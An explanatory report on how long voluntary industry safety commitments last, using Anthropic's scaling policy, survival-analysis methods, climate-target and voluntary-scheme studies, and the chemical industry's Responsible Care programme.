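# How long voluntary industry safety commitments last, and what the record suggests for AI companies

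## What it means for a commitment to last

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by a company or industry to do something that no law requires. Chemical makers, advertisers, banks, internet platforms and biologists have made such promises, some decades ago, and since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made them too. Many of the older promises have had time to weaken, end or become law, so their history partly shows how long such commitments last. But the answer depends heavily on what counts as lasting.

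Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to the results. In the first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever the safeguards its models required were not in place. Version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026, dropped that pause pledge but left existing safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the only firm promises to delay apply in scenarios that depend on what competitors are doing. The pledge therefore lasted two years and five months, while the policy is still in effect after more than three years.

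Both figures are correct because they measure different things. A commitment has an organisation or document that carries it, a central duty (the thing the promise was for) and, if several firms sign, a membership. Any of these can outlast the others. In Anthropic's case, the document outlasted the duty to pause. Treating that duty as central is a judgement, but the company itself, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". A duty can also partly outlast its organisation. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) notes that when Congress eliminated the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a new board inside the Department of Transportation to carry out the remaining functions. An alliance can lose most of its members while keeping its office and full text, and it can gain members after the text has been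 weakened.

How long a commitment lasts also doesn't show whether a company acts on it. On 30 November 2026, nine months after its pledge ended, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model to strengthen the safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This was roughly what the old pledge had described, though other pressures were at work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported mounting criticism of the company from the AI safety community. Even while the pledge stood, Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. Start and end dates alone don't distinguish a commitment that held under pressure from one that was never tested.

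A commitment's lifetime shows only how long it persisted, and even compliance does not prove any effect on safety. *Regulatory Commitment to Negotiated Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002) describes a 1995 agreement in which Germany's main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled in return that it would hold off on an energy tax. If a recession had caused the cuts, industry would have kept its word without the agreement changing anything. A commitment's effects can also outlast it. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons misuse, and it kept those filters when it dropped its pause pledge. This is the company's account of its own policy, so it warrants some caution.

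### Outcomes and clocks

At any given date a commitment falls into one of five categories.

| Outcome | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Still running | The commitment is in force, with visible activity or enforcement |
| Dormant | It is formally in force, with no sign of activity or enforcement |
| Fulfilled | It had a set goal or end date, reached it and closed |
| Abandoned | Its makers withdrew it, its organisation closed, or its makers openly stopped following it, and no law took its place |
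| Converted into law | A binding rule took over its central duty |

Material weakening can come before any of the five. It is a change, or an open failure to comply, that removes a central duty or makes it optional. Tidying the wording or moving a reporting date does not count.

A commitment can be fulfilled only if it has a defined end point, which many safety promises lack. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a small example of a goal that had one. The company set a goal for testing its own safeguards, due on 1 January 2027, completed it on 6 October 2026 and took it off the list. An open-ended promise to behave well can never be completed in this way, so a set of such promises will show no fulfilments even if everyone keeps them.

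A commitment can be converted into law whether it succeeded or failed. Delmas and Terlaak point out that when a negotiated agreement fails, the authorities may impose the regulation that industry was trying to avoid. That counts as conversion, and so does a law that copies a widely admired scheme. The test is whether the law takes over the commitment's central duty. A law that makes AI companies publish their safety policies converts a promise to publish them, but a promise to pause remains voluntary.

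A commitment's duration is measured from the date it takes effect, which may be well after it is announced. Each case has two durations: the time to the first material weakening and the time to the end. Medical statisticians follow a similar practice. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) insist on stating what the event is and when observation starts and finishes. By these rules, Anthropic's policy had weakened materially by 2.4 years but is still in effect, while the pause pledge, treated as a separate commitment, was abandoned at 2.4 years. Either reading is acceptable, provided the two aren't mixed in one count.

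A joint scheme counts as one case however many firms sign it, so it does not end when a single firm leaves, and its dates should appear alongside membership figures. A dormant commitment also counts as surviving, because nobody has ended it. This raises the survival figures, so a total that relies heavily on dormant cases should show them separately. The date of first weakening can also be a matter of opinion. Williams and Freund note that the second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, broadened a clause letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. A strict coder could count that as the first material weakening, 13 months into the policy.

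### Base rates and the choice of cases

The base rate of an outcome is how often it occurred among comparable past cases. These cases are the reference class, and the base rate depends heavily on which cases someone chooses to include.

Research on American federal agencies shows that survival rates depend partly on how a study defines death and which cases it includes. According to *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 15 percent of the agencies existing in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Lewis looked at 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them, or 59 percent, had gone by the end of that period. (His article prints 62 percent, which does not match his own count.) Kuipers and colleagues explain that part of the gap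 comes from the definition of death. Lewis counted an agency as dead when both its name and its function changed, whereas Kaufman required the boundary around the group of people to disappear. Another part comes from differences in which agencies each study sampled.

With voluntary schemes, too, it is tempting to pick a convenient reference class. Delmas and Terlaak separate promises that an industry makes alone, programmes that a regulator designs and firms join, and agreements that the two negotiate. In the Netherlands, some negotiated agreements have the force of civil contracts. A company's own safety policy is more like a promise an industry makes alone, so we could learn little about it from a base rate drawn from Dutch contracts.

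Even with a well-chosen class of commitments, the percentage that ended doesn't show how long they lasted. A finding that half have ended means something quite different for three-year-old pledges than for forty-year-old ones. Clark and colleagues make the same point about a lung cancer trial in which 81 percent of one group and 69 percent of the other relapsed. Those percentages don't show how long the patients stayed well before relapsing.

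### The survival curve, worked by hand

A survival curve shows the share of commitments still in force at each age. The hazard is the chance that a commitment still in force ends in the next short period, usually quoted per year, and it can change with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that over the first fifty years of an American government agency's life, the risk of termination rises to a peak at about year five and then falls.

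Some commitments are still in force, so their full lifetimes are unknown. A pledge that began six years ago and still stands has a lifetime of at least six years. Statisticians call such a case censored, and it still provides information. Simon illustrates this with an experiment on 25 flies in which somebody leaves the cage open on day 70, after 15 flies have died, and the other 10 escape. The experimenter still knows the median lifetime, because the thirteenth fly had already died, and also knows that the 10 escapees outlived the other 15.

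The standard method for using this partial knowledge is the product-limit or Kaplan–Meier estimate. For every age at which something ends, count the cases in force and under observation just before (n) and the cases that end at that age (d). The share surviving to age t is then

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one bracket for each ending age up to t. When nothing is censored, the formula collapses into an ordinary percentage. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, give the example of 100 patients, of whom 5 die at the end of the first year and 10 at the end of the second: 95/100 × 85/95 is 85 percent, as anyone would have said without the formula. It earns its keep when cases drop out of view partway.

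Here are five invented pledges. Pledge A's makers abandoned it after 2 years. Pledge B is still in effect after 3 years. A law replaced pledge C after 4 years. Pledge D's makers abandoned it after 6 years, and pledge E is still in effect after 10.

| Age in years | In force just before | Endings | Fraction getting through | Share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 53% |
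| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 27% |

The formula counts pledge B among the five at year two but not at year four, when only C, D and E are old enough to be informative. Two of the five pledges (D and E) are known to have lasted five years, which is 40 percent. If B does too, the figure will be 60 percent. The curve gives 53 percent because it sensibly assumes that B has the same two-in-three chance of getting past year four that the older pledges had.

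Dropping the pledges still in force, to keep only "complete" histories, leaves lifetimes of 2, 4 and 6 years. The estimated share in force at five years falls from 53 percent to 33 percent, and no pledge appears to last past six years, although pledge E is still in force at ten. The estimated hazard roughly doubles. All five pledges spent 25 years in force and produced three endings, which is 12 percent a year if the risk is steady. The three finished pledges produced the same three endings in only 12 years, or 25 percent a year. Dropping unfinished cases always makes commitments look shorter-lived than they are, because it removes years of survival but no endings.

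The method assumes what Clark and colleagues call noninformative censoring, meaning that cases that leave observation face the same future risk as those that stay. This is reasonable for a pledge that leaves observation only because it was still in force when the study period ended. It is much less reasonable for an obscure scheme that researchers lost track of, since failing schemes tend to stop communicating publicly.

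So far we have counted all endings alike, but abandonment and conversion into law are competing outcomes because once one has happened, the other cannot. The method described by Satagopan and colleagues multiplies the share still in force just before each ending by the fraction that ended in that way. For abandonment, this gives 1 × 1/5 at year two and 8/15 × 1/2 at year six, a total of 7/15, or 47 percent. For conversion, it gives 4/5 × 1/3, which is 4/15, or 27 percent. The remaining 4/15 are still in force.

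Treating pledge C as merely censored raises the estimate of abandonment to 60 percent, because the calculation then wrongly assumes that C could still be abandoned as D was. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* (Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas, 2021) found a version of this error in an early study of Covid-19 patients on the drug remdesivir. That study, by Grein and colleagues, mishandled the patients who died and so overstated how many improved. For voluntary commitments, the error would overstate abandonment most in industries where legislators were most active.

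Five cases are far too few for these percentages to mean much. The last step, from 53 to 27 percent, depends on one pledge, and everything after year six on E alone. Larger samples have the same weakness at the right-hand end of the plot, where few cases are old enough to count, and Clark and colleagues suggest ending the plot there. Some commitments may also never end. Lewis worried about this for agencies because his models assumed that every surviving agency would eventually end. When he reran them with the surviving agencies lasting up to a hundred years longer, the estimated effects of fixed agency characteristics shrank but remained statistically significant.

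### Lists drawn from memory

These calculations are useful only if the sample of commitments is representative. Someone listing voluntary commitments will start with the ones that still exist, because those have websites, staff and anniversaries. This survivorship bias can be very large. Suppose ten pledges begin every year, five that last one year and five that last twenty. After two decades, about 5 short-lived and 100 long-lived pledges will be active at any time. About 95 percent of active pledges will be long-lived, even though half of all pledges made last only a year.

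Kaufman's sample of agencies shows the same thing in real data. Lewis objects that it left out every agency that died before 1923 and every agency created after 1923 that died before 1973, so it was "biased toward durable agencies". If the risk of dying peaks around year five, as Carpenter and Lewis found for a later set of agencies, then many of the agencies in Kaufman's 1923 sample had probably already survived their riskiest years.

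A list of commitments compiled from memory will also include too many famous failures. A promise broken in public draws news coverage, angers former supporters and sometimes leads to a hearing. Anthropic's pause pledge is an obvious example to pick because people complained loudly when it ended. People tend to forget quieter cases, such as a two-page trade association code that nobody renewed, a target that firms met on time, or a pledge that a minor regulation replaced. The list will therefore be especially short of commitments that were fulfilled or went dormant. Remembering the survivors makes commitments look more durable than they are, and remembering the scandals makes them look less durable, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

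Lewis could avoid the problem because the United States Government Manual lists agencies terminated since 1933 in an appendix. Voluntary promises have no general register of that kind. The nearest substitute is a list made at the start, such as all the firms that signed a pledge on its launch day. Every firm on the list then has to be followed to the end, including the forgotten ones.

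## What studies of many voluntary schemes have found

A few researchers have collected large sets of voluntary promises and recorded how each turned out. They mostly asked whether firms did what they had promised. There is less evidence on how long the promises lasted, and much of it is in the notes on individual cases.

### Scores for 161 schemes

The largest of these studies is *Using regulation as a last resort*, published in 2015 by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. For it, McCarthy and Morling searched the web for phrases such as "voluntary agreement" and "industry self-regulation" and kept the schemes they could score on at least one aspect of performance. This left 161 schemes, on subjects as varied as tobacco advertising, payday loans and whale watching. Most began in the 1990s or 2000s. About 58 percent came from the European Union,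 which then included Britain, and about two-thirds dealt with the environment.

Each scheme could get 0, 0.5 or 1 on three dimensions.

| Dimension | What earns a low score (0) | Schemes scored on it | Share of those scoring low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target achievement | Firms met half of the targets or fewer, or compliance was 50% or less | 91% | 64% |
| Target ambition | Targets were no stricter than business as usual, or too weak for the policy goal | 30% | 78% |
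| Uptake | Half of the relevant firms or fewer took part | 52% | 57% |

A scheme can fail on any one of these dimensions. Suppose an industry of equal-sized firms promises to cut a pollutant by 20 percent, and half of the firms sign up. If 80 percent of those make the full cut and every other firm does nothing, the industry's emissions fall by 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 percent, or 8 percent, even though most signatories kept their word. The RSPB therefore multiplied the scores together, so that a zero on any dimension gives a scheme an overall impact of zero. On that measure, 82 percent of the schemes scored zero.

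That headline figure is a harsh test of whether firms keep promises, because a pledge that every signatory honours still scores zero if only a minority of the industry joined. The 64 percent figure measures this more directly. It is the share of schemes scored on their targets that met no more than half of them, or had compliance of 50 percent or less. Only 23 percent got a high score, which required more than three-quarters.

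The data have large gaps. Only 16 percent of the schemes have a score on all three dimensions, and 42 percent have a score on just one. A scheme cannot get a low score on a dimension that was not scored, so the 82 percent figure is probably an underestimate. Among schemes with one score, 76 percent scored low on it. Among those with two or more, 86 percent had at least one low score, though the difference is not statistically significant. The gaps also inflate the best results. Nine percent of schemes got a perfect overall score, but none of them had scores on all three dimensions. Of the schemes that did, only Vinyl2010 had an overall score above zero. It was a ten-year programme in which European PVC makers promised to cut emissions and waste and to recycle more.

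Some of the scores rest on judgement. In 2008 British supermarkets promised to halve their use of single-use carrier bags by spring 2009, and later reported a cut of 48 percent. The RSPB's rules allow a gap of up to 10 percent, so this would have passed. But the supermarkets had compared only May with May 2006. Over the full year the cut was 41 percent, and the scheme got a low score, which seems fair. The low score for the first phase of the Courtauld Commitment, a British agreement on packaging and food waste, is harder to defend. It met two of its three targets, which falls in the published medium band, but missed the one the RSPB considered key.

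The charity behind the study campaigns for environmental law, so it has an interest in finding that voluntary schemes fail, and the study argues openly against the British government's policy of regulating only as a last resort. But it prints every score, and its case studies cite their evidence. For some schemes it relied on industry's own figures, which if anything would make those schemes look better. The larger weakness is that for most schemes nobody could tell what would have happened without them. For example, British plasterboard makers easily met a target for sending less waste to landfill, partly because construction was shrinking at the time.

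Fifty-three percent of environmental schemes scored low on target achievement, compared with 88 percent of the rest. Schemes with some government involvement averaged 0.31 across their scores, compared with 0.16 for schemes that industry ran alone. Schemes from before 1990, from the 1990s and from later did not differ significantly, so industries don't seem to have improved with practice. The study left out initiatives by individual firms, so none of the 161 schemes is directly comparable to a company's own safety policy.

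Its most useful comparison for policy concerns outside pressure. Among schemes that ran alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34 percent (roughly 21 of 63) scored medium or high on everything assessed, compared with 8 percent (roughly 8 of 98) of the others.

The difference is large, but the comparison group of 98 mixes schemes that faced no such pressure with schemes for which McCarthy and Morling found no information either way. If poorly documented schemes tend to get low scores, some of the gap reflects documentation rather than pressure. There is some sign of this, since schemes with at least two scores averaged 0.32 and schemes with only one averaged 0.18. The RSPB calls the result "indicative only". It also found no real difference between schemes under pressure from existing measures, which averaged 0.41, and those under pressure from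 threatened measures, which averaged 0.40.

### Company emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Climate targets offer better evidence about promises that companies make alone, because many of them expired in the same year. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms that had reported a 2020 target to CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80 percent of either a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

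Of the 1,041 firms, 633 (61 percent) met their targets and 88 (8.5 percent) reported missing one. The other 320 (31 percent) had not met their target and stopped reporting on it before the final results were due. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared".

Counting the 320 firms as failures raises the failure rate from one in twelve to nearly four in ten. Some of them had quietly dropped a target they were going to miss, while others had replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. By 2020, the airline's financial statements no longer mentioned its target for that year, and it had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. The change could generously be called an update, but nobody had to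 report whether the original target was met.

Jiang and colleagues used the firms' own emissions data to check the disappeared targets that specified an absolute cut, and found that 63 percent would have been missed. If the same share applies to all 320 disappeared targets, then about 290 of the 1,041 firms, or 28 percent, fell short. The pandemic explains little of this, because only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020.

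Even 28 percent may be too low. The study excludes firms that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, on the grounds that outside business events were probably the cause. This again assumes noninformative censoring, which looks optimistic here because a firm that expects to miss its target has a reason to stop reporting. The firms also reported their own progress. Those with 2020 targets already had better environmental performance than other firms reporting to CDP, so they were a favourable sample.

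Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of only 3 of the 88 reported misses and none of the disappearances. They located sustainability reports for 78 of the firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the miss. Missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of press coverage. Announcing one had improved both the ratings and the tone of coverage, so a firm could benefit from setting a target without a significant penalty on these measures for missing it.

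Only three of the firms that missed their 2020 climate targets made the news (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan), and all three had admitted the miss in their own reports. The CDP records contain at least 88 firms that missed their targets, and perhaps 290, so a list compiled from press coverage or memory can badly undercount quiet failures.

One result seems to conflict with the RSPB's finding about outside pressure. A smaller share of firms met their targets in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under scrutiny may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly. Alternatively, firms elsewhere may be claiming successes that an inspection would disprove. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but the first would mean that pressure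 sometimes leads firms to abandon commitments sooner.

Climate targets have since become common among large companies. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed one in 2025, and warns that many of these targets are at risk. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that rollbacks of net zero targets "remain the exception". This is some evidence that the targets last, but weak evidence of how they will end, because the 2030 and 2050 deadlines have not arrived and a count of announced rollbacks would have missed most of what happened to the 2020 targets.

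### Who follows through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied individual industrial sites rather than whole companies. They looked at American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 and asked when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes self-regulation will reform the worst performers.

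The RSPB and Short and Toffel studied different threats, which may explain why the result on sanctions seems to contradict the RSPB's findings. The RSPB looked mostly at the prospect of a new law for a whole industry if its scheme disappointed, while Short and Toffel looked at enforcement of an existing law against particular facilities. A site that promises to police itself while facing a penalty may mainly want to avoid the penalty.

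Carmakers have made two large pledges with clear deadlines and kept only one. In 1998 the European manufacturers' association agreed with the European Commission to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars by 25 percent, to 140 grams per kilometre, by 2008. According to the RSPB, the Commission had hoped for a tougher target. In 2007 the Commission concluded that the agreement had brought some improvement but had not succeeded. In 2009, after the voluntary commitment had lasted 11 years, the EU replaced it with a binding limit backed by penalties.

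The other pledge dates from 2016, when 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all new cars. The system brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. The deadline was the production year beginning in September 2022. In December 2023 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which had negotiated the pledge with the federal road safety regulator, reported that all 20 had fulfilled it for light vehicles. In 2024 the regulator issued a rule that requires considerably more, including braking for pedestrians in the dark.

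One plausible reason for the difference is that a manufacturer can decide to fit a part to every car it builds, whereas its average emissions also depend on which models people buy. The braking pledge was also easy to check, car by car.

A promise to change the hardware can still be so weak that firms could keep it and leave most of the problem in place. In 2001, with legislation already in preparation, European car manufacturers signed an agreement to make car fronts safer for pedestrians. Critics estimated that it would give 75 percent less protection against fatal injury than the tests recommended by a European expert committee. The RSPB scored it low on both ambition and achievement, and the European Parliament and Council asked for legislation instead.

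### How the schemes ended

How well a scheme performs is a poor guide to how long it lasts, because a scheme that works badly can run for decades. The British pharmaceutical industry has had a voluntary code on the promotion of prescription medicines since 1958. The RSPB gave it a low score for compliance, yet it was still operating in 2015. Evidence on how schemes end has to come from the 75 case studies in the RSPB's study, because it lists the other 86 schemes with only scores and no dates.

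A rough count of those 75 gives the following picture as of 2015.

| What had happened | Schemes | Share of the 75 |
|---|---|---|
| A law, tax or ban had taken over | 13 | 17% |
| Law had taken over in part, or in some places | 3 | 4% |
| Officials or reviewers had proposed new law | 6 | 8% |
| The scheme had collapsed, stalled or lapsed with no law in its place | 3 | 4% |
| None of these | 50 | 67% |

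Some of the 50 in the last row had reached a planned end date. One was a 1997 agreement on the standby power of televisions and video recorders, which manufacturers fulfilled early. Others were still running, and in many cases the available information ends at the last evaluation. Some of the classifications are debatable. Carrier bags, for example, are in the second row because Wales had brought in a compulsory charge and other parts of Britain were following.

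Laws usually replaced schemes that had performed poorly. Ten of the 13 schemes had scored low on their targets, two had scored high and one had no score for them. One of the high scorers was a 1995 agreement by Czech detergent makers to phase out phosphates. By 2005 the members had stopped selling laundry detergents that contained them, but membership had fallen from almost 90 percent of producers to 50 percent. Other producers still sold detergents with phosphates, so the government legislated for everyone. The other high scorer was the British chemical industry's agreement on energy efficiency, which had reached its early milestones when a new tax on industrial energy replaced it.

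Competition from companies that had not joined also contributed to two of the three endings that involved no law. British suppliers of plastic farm film funded a recycling scheme through a levy, but competitors outside the scheme undercut them, and it shut down within about two years. European makers of household appliances had met their targets and covered 90 percent of the market, but in 2007 they announced that they would not renew their agreement. They asked for binding standards instead, partly because importers outside the agreement were gaining market share.

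Ten of the 13 schemes that gave way to law have a usable date at each end.

| Scheme | Start | Law, tax or ban | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry energy agreement (UK) | 1997 | 2001 | 4 |
| Codes to protect seabirds from fishing (New Zealand) | 2004 | 2008 | 4 |
| Lobbyists' voluntary register (UK) | 2010 | 2014 | 4 |
| Company reporting of greenhouse gases (UK) | 2008 | 2013 | 5 |
| Tobacco advertising agreement (UK) | 1994 | 2002 | 8 |
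| Charter on smoking in pubs and restaurants (UK) | 1999 | 2007 | 8 |
| Carmakers' emissions agreement (EU) | 1998 | 2009 | 11 |
| Rest period for dolphins from tour boats (New Zealand) | 1999 | 2010 | 11 |
| Cigarette vending machine code (UK) | 1998 | 2011 | 13 |
| Sunbed code (UK) | 1995 | 2010 | 15 |

The ten voluntary schemes in the table were replaced by law after a median of eight years. This figure does not show how long voluntary schemes in general last before a law replaces them, because the table leaves out the 1958 medicines code and every other scheme that no law had replaced by 2015. Seven of the ten schemes are also British.

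The RSPB did not systematically collect the dates needed for a survival curve. Jiang and colleagues come closer, since the CDP records contain the last year each firm reported on its target. But all of those targets were set to end in 2020, so they can't show how long an open-ended promise lasts. Neither study records when a commitment was first materially weakened. Those dates have to come from the histories of particular industries.

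## Chemicals: Responsible Care and the programmes with end dates

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's own programme for safety, health and the environment. Canadian producers made it compulsory for members of their trade association in 1985, American producers adopted it in 1988, and both programmes are still running. They have lasted partly by changing, and American members now have duties that the first members never agreed to.

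### How it began

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote its first statement on responsible care in 1979. It was one page of good intentions and bound nobody. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe how slowly it gained force. A dozen companies signed it in 1983, but several others balked, partly because their lawyers worried that a judge might treat it as the standard of care after an accident. Then, in December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At a special meeting the following month, members voted unanimously to make the programme mandatory, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada, as the association now calls itself. (Moffet and colleagues date the change to 1984.)

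Chemical companies acted together because the public tended to judge them as a single industry. When Dow Canada measured opinion around its plants in the early 1980s, people within six kilometres had views about Dow itself. People further away judged Dow by the whole industry's reputation, so running a plant well did little for Dow's reputation among them if another company had a disaster. The producers also hoped to head off regulation, since the Canadian government was reviewing its law on toxic substances.

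American companies had the same problem. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, as King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and required every member to take part. King and Lenox give the date as October 1989, when the members ratified it. A company could avoid this requirement by staying out of the association.

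### A code without penalties

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution and customers' handling of products. They specified what activities companies had to carry out but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper.

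Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Companies had no deadline at first. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant who added up the totals knew how any individual member was doing. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it says it has never expelled anyone.

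Outsiders who tried to check on member facilities got little information. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 facilities with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and 17 percent of those, or about one in ten of all the facilities called, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

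The association tightened the rules gradually. In 1994 it offered members an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders. In 1996 its board set a deadline of 31 December 1999 for putting every practice in place, and started giving a committee the names of lagging companies. In June 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. About half had undergone the optional review by then. But a review only established that a company had, say, a documented plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan worked, and the company decided who could read the report.

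Canada's programme was stricter. Companies had three years from joining to carry out all 152 elements of its codes, and from 1994 a team that included someone from the local community verified their work. By the late 1990s the Canadian association had lost only two members over the programme, and it had asked one of them to leave for neglecting public outreach.

Expulsion was also possible in the United States, at least in chemical distribution. The National Association of Chemical Distributors set up its own code in 1991, made on-site audits by an outside firm compulsory in 1998, and expelled nine companies that refused them. Nash attributes the stricter regime to commercial pressure from the manufacturers who supplied the distributors. They were already demanding audits, and the distributors preferred a single set.

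### Certification, and the law catching up

A 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original activities in 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, issued a process safety standard in 1992. By 2002, companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme, which no longer distinguished them from other companies.

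The association responded in June 2002 by approving a new requirement that members be certified by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. Certificates must be renewed every three years. The auditors check that a company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress, but they don't hold it to any particular level of emissions.

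This history is hard to classify because most of the original duties could be recorded as converted into law within 14 years, but the programme itself has not ended. The American programme also has no obvious date at which it materially weakened, because the association mostly added requirements. A more sceptical reading is that there was little to weaken, since the first version set no performance levels and carried no penalties.

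The American Chemistry Council still requires its members to participate, and auditors have carried out more than 2,000 audits at members' facilities since 2004, according to its *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026). In February 2026 the Canadian association agreed to require its own members to use the American certification model, which had been optional for them, as it announced in *Canada and U.S. Chemistry Leaders Strengthen Responsible Care® through MOU* (2026). The two associations say the change will avoid duplicate audits. The change could prove to be the Canadian programme's first material weakening if the local codes and the community's part in verification disappear along with the old audits, but it is too early to tell.

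### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American plants report their yearly releases of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Members tended to be large and owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox compared them with all the other chemical firms.

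Because the chemicals differ so much in toxicity, King and Lenox divided the amount of each one released by the smallest accidental spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so 10 pounds of arsenic count for as much as 50,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant would normally release in that year, given its number of employees and its branch of the industry. Each plant's score was the gap between its actual releases and this estimate, and a firm's score was the average across its plants, weighted by their size. A firm improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

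Responsible Care members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about the same rate. But the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership brought no visible reduction in toxic releases than that it slowed members' improvement. King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of penalties, which let poor performers benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

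Companies also choose whether to join, which can distort this kind of comparison. A firm that finds its pollution hard to cut might join to learn from others, and joining would then seem to have slowed its progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by predicting a plant's membership partly from conditions at the same company's other plants. In their example, pressure from local regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make Dow more likely to join. Joining brings Dow's Louisiana plant into the programme too, but the New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution changes anyway, the programme is a plausible cause.

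The early results, from 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, showed no average reduction in pollution per employee, and some versions of the calculation showed toxicity-weighted air pollution rising by 7 to 9 percent. The final estimate, from 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

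The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread between a company's plants. If Dow's engineers took a solution from a New Jersey plant and used it in Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would fall for reasons unrelated to the programme. But that would make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, so it can't easily explain an increase in pollution.

### Accidents

The same two researchers found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but one is more than four times the other, so the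 size of the benefit is very uncertain.

A programme might reduce accidents without reducing pollution because accidents are more conspicuous and hurt both the company responsible and its competitors. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory programme. Members therefore seem to have gained some protection from each other's mistakes. This gave them a reason to keep Responsible Care going whether or not it reduced their emissions, and may be part of why the programme has lasted so long.

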